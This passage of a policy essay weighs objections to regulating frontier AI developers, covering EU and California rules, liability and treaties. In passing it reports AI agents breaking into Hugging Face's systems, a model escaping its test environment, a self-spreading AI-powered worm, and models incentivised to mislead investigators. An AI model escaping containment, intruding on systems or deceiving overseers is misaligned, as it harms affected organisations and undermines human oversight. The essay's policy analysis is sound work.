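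The market would also have few customers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built more than half of the models that Epoch AI lists as trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and a private regulator that lost one of these companies as a customer might lose a third of its income. Bond issuers pay the credit rating agencies, which gave top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Hadfield and Clark rely on government oversight to prevent similar failures by private regulators, but the government would then need much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

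### Objections to rules that change

Companies buy chips and plan training runs many months ahead, so changing their duties midway can waste a lot of money. Bertuzzi sees the EU's threshold as an early test of whether adaptability is compatible with legal predictability. A fixed procedure for changes makes the two largely compatible. The regulator could apply a new threshold only to runs that begin at least six months after it announces the change. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, in six months, which is a small error for a threshold set only to the nearest power of ten. Some newly discovered dangers would require a faster response, so the regulator would also need a narrow emergency power that expires quickly.

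A more serious objection is that revising rules makes regulatory capture more likely. A legislature debates a statute in public, but a technical revision attracts mainly the people it affects, and each round gives them another chance to weaken the rule. France and Germany openly sought a higher threshold to help their own companies. The pool of experts is also small, and people in it move between employers. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that this affected their advice, and a state that wants able staff has to hire from the same pool. These moves are still a good reason to make regulators publish the evidence they used, whom they met and why they decided as they did.

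Companies also lobby against fixed rules, and they succeeded in defeating SB 1047 as a whole. The risk in adaptive regulation is that they could weaken the rules through small changes that hardly anyone notices.

Letting officials revise the threshold also weakens democratic control. The EU's compute figure is legally a technical detail, but in practice it decides which models come under the heavier duties. Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered at most four. Whether to release the rest from those duties is a political question. The veto held by Parliament and the Council is a reasonable answer, because it lets elected politicians stop a change without having to draft one. California's legislators keep full control, but they have to find time for every adjustment.

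### Does adaptation only ever loosen?

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI has become the main evidence that revising AI rules means deregulation. The Commission proposed this package of amendments in November 2025, and it became law the following July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, it postponed the duties from August 2027 to August 2028.

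Other changes reduced the burden on companies. The amended Act narrows the definition of a safety component, which keeps some systems out of the high-risk category. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must take measures to support that understanding. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that small and medium-sized firms may also file simpler documentation.

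But the package also tightened the law. Since December 2 the EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Act already required the Commission to keep its list of prohibited practices under review, and the legislators cited the spread of such systems since 2024. The AI Office gained wider powers over systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The duties for frontier models did not change, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on schedule.

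The Omnibus is a weaker test of adaptive regulation than it appears, because it was a new statute and did not rest on any finding that high-risk systems were safer than expected. The stated reason for the postponement was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and the European Parliament's briefing reports that the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

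Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and objects that the revision loosened it too little. People who wanted stricter rules can agree that delaying a rule does not show whether it is right.

The delay set a bad precedent. Companies' experts sit on the committees that write the standards, and they have now seen that late standards lead to later duties. There is no evidence that anybody stalled on purpose, but a better design would bring in a simple interim rule if the standards were late. The Commission first proposed to start the duties once it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the dates that are now law. The legislators chose fixed dates to provide legal certainty. But companies had little certainty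 until the amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

Scheduled revision can also tighten rules, as it has for American air quality. The Environmental Protection Agency set its first annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997, and lowered it to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024, as studies linked lower levels of pollution to early deaths. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a court to strike down the latest limit. It went to court because it could not simply drop the limit itself, and replacing it would require new notice, evidence and reasons.

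## Objections to regulating frontier developers at all

Instead of regulating frontier developers, some critics would regulate what people do with AI, or rely on lawsuits or treaties. Others think the rules protect the largest companies, or miss the models most likely to cause harm. Some of the people most worried about AI consider the rules inadequate, because a developer can obey all of them and still build something catastrophic.

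### Regulating uses instead of models

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for regulating how AI is used in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society as electricity did, profoundly but over decades, with people and organisations staying in control. In a later post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

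On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. A criminal might use one program to collect personal details from social media, a language model to write a persuasive email, and another program to exploit the stolen passwords. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Controls on the model will therefore either block many legitimate requests or let the criminal's through. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong at the points where attacks reach their targets, and that regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI in particular sectors. Lorica also prefers to apply existing law to AI applications by default.

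They reason similarly about loss of control. They think risks arise mainly from deployment, and that an organisation will trust a system with important decisions only after it has behaved well in less important ones. A system that took its instructions too literally, they argue, would fail long before it was given important decisions.

The events of July 2026 weakened the case for regulating only how AI is used. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone having decided to let them in. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out that the summer's attacks, which also hit government websites in Australia and the United States, came from research and testing, not commercial use. A few of the agents in July ran on a model that OpenAI sells, but OpenAI itself was running them, so a law about customers' uses would not have applied.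 MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research.

Counting a cybersecurity test as a use of a model does not rescue the objection, because a law on that use would still regulate frontier developers by requiring them to contain, monitor and report on their internal models. Much of what went wrong in July, however, was ordinary carelessness, which workplace and laboratory laws routinely address.

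Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies may sell. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes.

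SB 53 does rather well by these criteria. It is precautionary, but a legislature passed it, and it mostly requires developers to document things. The order that took Anthropic's two best models off the market in June does badly on all three. Narayanan and Kapoor rate voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure and chip export controls as a modest one, although they doubt that export controls keep dangerous abilities from spreading. They support transparency requirements, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but they oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people can get powerful AI by requiring licences to build models or banning open weights.

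Opponents of regulation also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. Estimates of catastrophic risk differ by orders of magnitude because there is no record of similar events or precise model to base them on. This objection is strong against licensing but much weaker against incident reporting, which is one of the few ways to improve the estimates.

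Some opponents of regulating frontier developers propose resilience instead, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and recover. They would pay experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids, and would screen orders for synthetic DNA. As a precedent, they cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence.

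The Hugging Face incident gives opponents of regulation some evidence. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models to fight off the intrusion, because the American government had made the companies limit their models' cybersecurity skills as a condition of release. The restriction was meant to hinder attackers, but it left Hugging Face to defend itself with Chinese models.

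Still, a hospital cannot prepare for a kind of attack that only a developer's staff have seen. Capability tests and incident reports can give hospitals advance warning, and Narayanan and Kapoor include early warning systems among the measures they want. They also acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience, which takes money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies. If the American government is bad at all of these, the resilience measures that governments actually fund may protect people less than the essays suggest.

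### Do the rules protect incumbents?

One objection is that regulation favours large companies. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, so a cost that a leader can easily bear may stop a challenger. OpenAI made this argument in its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, writing that large firms can absorb such costs and that "early-stage teams often cannot".

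A year later, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that Darren Kimura, a technology executive, suspects such rules could preserve OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says its new safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

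Exemptions considerably weaken the argument that regulation protects the largest developers from competition. A California committee first proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million for SB 53 to spare smaller start-ups, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The final law set the threshold at $500 million. If full compliance cost $5 million a year, an exempt start-up would pay little of this, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay 1% of its revenue, and one with $10 billion would pay 0.05%. The most disadvantaged companies would therefore be mid-sized ones, large enough to lose the exemption but much smaller than the leaders. Even for them, not all costs are fixed. Monitoring uses compute for each session it covers, so its cost rises with activity.

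OpenAI denies wanting regulation to shield it from competitors. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs asks Congress for mandatory rules that apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" (Lehane, 2026). Lehane argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, since these laboratories now largely set their own rules. But OpenAI gives up little by proposing to exempt firms that are nowhere near competing with it.

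AI companies may also support regulation to reassure investors. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, reads the chief executives' apocalyptic warnings as misdirection. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe an open letter that accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories include people with very different views about how dangerous AI is.

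A company's statements cannot settle what its motives are, because a company that wanted protection from competitors would say the same things. Its actions when its interests differ from the public's are better evidence.

| Evidence | What capture predicts | What sincere support predicts | OpenAI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on its own costs | It asks for rules it already meets | It also asks for rules it would have to change to meet | It asked California to require monitoring after strengthening its own |
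| Federal and state law | It wants a mild federal law that overrides stricter state ones | It accepts a federal minimum that states can exceed | It supports state laws until Congress acts, and wants a national standard |
| Liability | It accepts paperwork but resists paying for harm | It accepts both | It backed a bill that limits liability |
| Enforcement | It disputes or weakens the rules when they apply to it | It cooperates even when this is expensive | Its first public dispute under SB 53 is described below |

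Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* is probably the most awkward entry for OpenAI. A company that fears a catastrophe and wants strong incentives to prevent one has little reason to ask for protection from liability for it. OpenAI's defenders could answer that open-ended liability might bankrupt a company over something it could not have foreseen. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported that a watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied this, and a disputed accusation is not much evidence either way.

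Congress may soon provide a better test of OpenAI's sincerity. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that, as drafted, this override could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties, leaving developers with neither set of rules. Hashim and colleagues report that the November version contains a federal floor, meaning a minimum standard that states can exceed. Lobbying for such a floor would be evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, while lobbying to stop states from exceeding it would be evidence against. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has already given a large sum to a political fund that supports replacing the many state rules with one federal rule, according to Kim (2026), a Korean-language report on the company's change of position.

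A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule is good, so legislators can mostly set them aside and ask whether a new entrant could afford to comply and whether each duty reduces a danger. Motives matter most in details that outsiders find hard to judge, such as a definition that matches what one company has already built.

### Models outside the rules' reach

Even a fair rule may apply to the wrong models. The frontier laws cover a few large developers, but other people can soon get similar abilities from open-weight models, developers abroad, or agents built on smaller models. The laws may then burden the companies that are easiest to supervise while the danger shifts to systems they don't cover.

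How soon publicly available AI catches up with the frontier matters a great deal. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that the gap was "at most a few months". That is a judgement about abilities in general, so the delay for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. But even on a generous reading, the gap is much shorter than the three years that an ISO standard typically takes.

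A delay of a few months can still be useful. If a frontier model good at finding software flaws appears in January and an open-weight equivalent follows in May, defenders have four months to repair the flaws the first model found. They get this time only if the first developer tests for the skill, tells people about it and limits access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The rules would then delay the spread of an ability without preventing it, and their value would depend on how people used the delay.

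Open-weight models misbehave in the same ways as closed ones. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also escaped its test environment, although it did not intrude on anyone else's systems, and argues that the government's review should include open-weight models. Lehane warns against letting safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name", and says that most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. Both could be right if the review applied to any model with the relevant skill, whether or not its developer published the weights.

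Compute gives the United States some influence over foreign developers that its safety laws do not. Hashim, in *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, argues that America can slow China's AI development as long as China trains its advanced models on American chips. This influence depends on export controls that smugglers have partly evaded, and it can slow developers without making them test anything. The EU's rules also cover foreign companies, but a model whose weights are on the internet reaches European users whether or not its developer cooperates.

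Matias and Zhang (2026) take the objection furthest in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's law, which they consider an important step. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face incident, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find the worm more worrying than OpenAI's accident. The frontier laws would probably not have required anyone to report such a worm, because the models that powered it did not belong to the large developers.

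They make two main proposals. Regulators should judge an agent's risk by how independently it acts, where people deploy it and which tools it can use, because training compute measures none of these. The duty to report incidents with an open-weight model should extend to every company that adapts, hosts or uses it, because the developer cannot see what happens to the model after release. They also want reporting to be cheap and in a standard format. They warn that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead the people investigating them.

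A wider reporting duty would bring in far more reports. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. If 1% of 200,000 tools each produced one reportable incident a year, a state office would receive 2,000 reports, or about eight every working day. It could count and sort these but not investigate most of them. The frontier rules concern about a dozen companies, so an official can read everything they send. This suggests requiring detailed reports from frontier companies and only short standard forms from the much larger group of tool developers.

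Some rules work regardless of which AI model people use. AB 1864, a bill that California's legislature had passed by September, would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. Screening would catch a dangerous order whether the buyer used an open-weight model, a foreign model or no AI at all. OpenAI endorsed the bill together with others on independent assessors and auditors, and there seems to be no reason a state couldn't adopt both kinds of rules.

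### Liability or a treaty instead

Unlike the three tools, liability does not require the government to know how to make AI safe. If developers must pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions, and courts intervene only after harm has occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who think liability suits AI better than approaches that depend on assessing the risks in advance. But both pairs of writers also note that it can be unclear what caused a harm, and that liability may discourage useful technology.

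California has moved in this direction with AB 316, a 2025 law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case. *The U.S.'s Biggest State by Population and Economy* describes the law less exactly, as making developers liable for the actions of autonomous systems they build.

Liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the worst harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with assets of $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap. Lorica asks how insurers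 would price a risk that is hard to measure and has almost no history of losses, and how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

The answers would have to come largely from information the three tools produce. Records of what an agent did help establish causation, and a court can compare the developer's conduct with a safety standard. Insurers could use test results and incident reports in place of a history of losses. Liability can replace some detailed rules, especially for common and moderate harms, but it needs disclosure to work well and also gives companies a reason to resist it.

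A treaty is meant to address competition between countries, which a national law cannot do. MacCarthy and Beier compare competition between AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down until they can control their models, but a company that slows down alone risks a permanent loss, so none of them do. The same reasoning applies to countries. Lehane writes that OpenAI is increasingly convinced that compatible international standards will be necessary, including on when development should slow or stop.

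If the premise about competition is right, national rules will always be somewhat too lax, because each government fears falling behind. But waiting for a treaty before building national rules would delay the treaty too. No government would sign one without a way to check that the others were complying. It would want to know who is training large models, what the models can do and what has gone wrong, and national regulators would provide the first evidence on all three. A country also needs domestic law to make its own companies obey whatever it signs.

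### Recording danger without stopping it

The opposite objection is that transparency requirements do far too little. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticises Anthropic's chief executive for warning of civilisational catastrophe while calling transparency legislation "the right place to start". If a developer may be about to cause an irreversible disaster, requiring it to publish its safety framework and file a report afterwards will not prevent the disaster.

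Proposals that sound stronger can share this weakness. Khan examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was not finished by a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the centre's staffing. If developers submitted three models a month and the centre could evaluate only two, a third of the models would reach the public without a completed evaluation.

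The laws do not even produce a reliable record of danger. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) take the Hugging Face intrusion as proof that governments need better information-sharing requirements.

Supporters of the present laws reply that these are a first stage and will produce evidence that justifies stronger ones. They have been partly right, in that stronger measures are now being proposed, but SB 53's disclosures contributed little to this. On November 18, according to Hashim and colleagues, a report commissioned by Governor Newsom called for California to have the power to order emergency shutdowns and to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor on its own. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said that from January he will work with the legislature on the recommendations. The July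 intrusion became known without SB 53's disclosures, and the recent alarm about self-improvement came largely from a report on Anthropic and figures from OpenAI that no law had required.

A better defence of the three tools is that a power to stop development depends on them. Someone has to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. Lorica asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or letting an agent run experiments and pick the best result. By either definition, it may already be routine. An official who can order a shutdown would also need monitors, tests and reports to learn that a catastrophe is imminent. On this defence, the tools are necessary but not enough on their own.

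Whether regulation looks too weak or premature depends on how soon AI will have large effects. Hashim and colleagues write that, by some estimates, recursive self-improvement could arrive by the summer of 2027. On that timetable, a law that gathers evidence for the next law is too slow, and California's emergency powers look modest. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the large effects will take decades, the same powers look like a permanent expansion of government based on a guess. A shutdown power that a legislature had debated and passed would at least follow the normal process, which the June order bypassed, but it would still restrict companies before anyone had shown that the harm was real.
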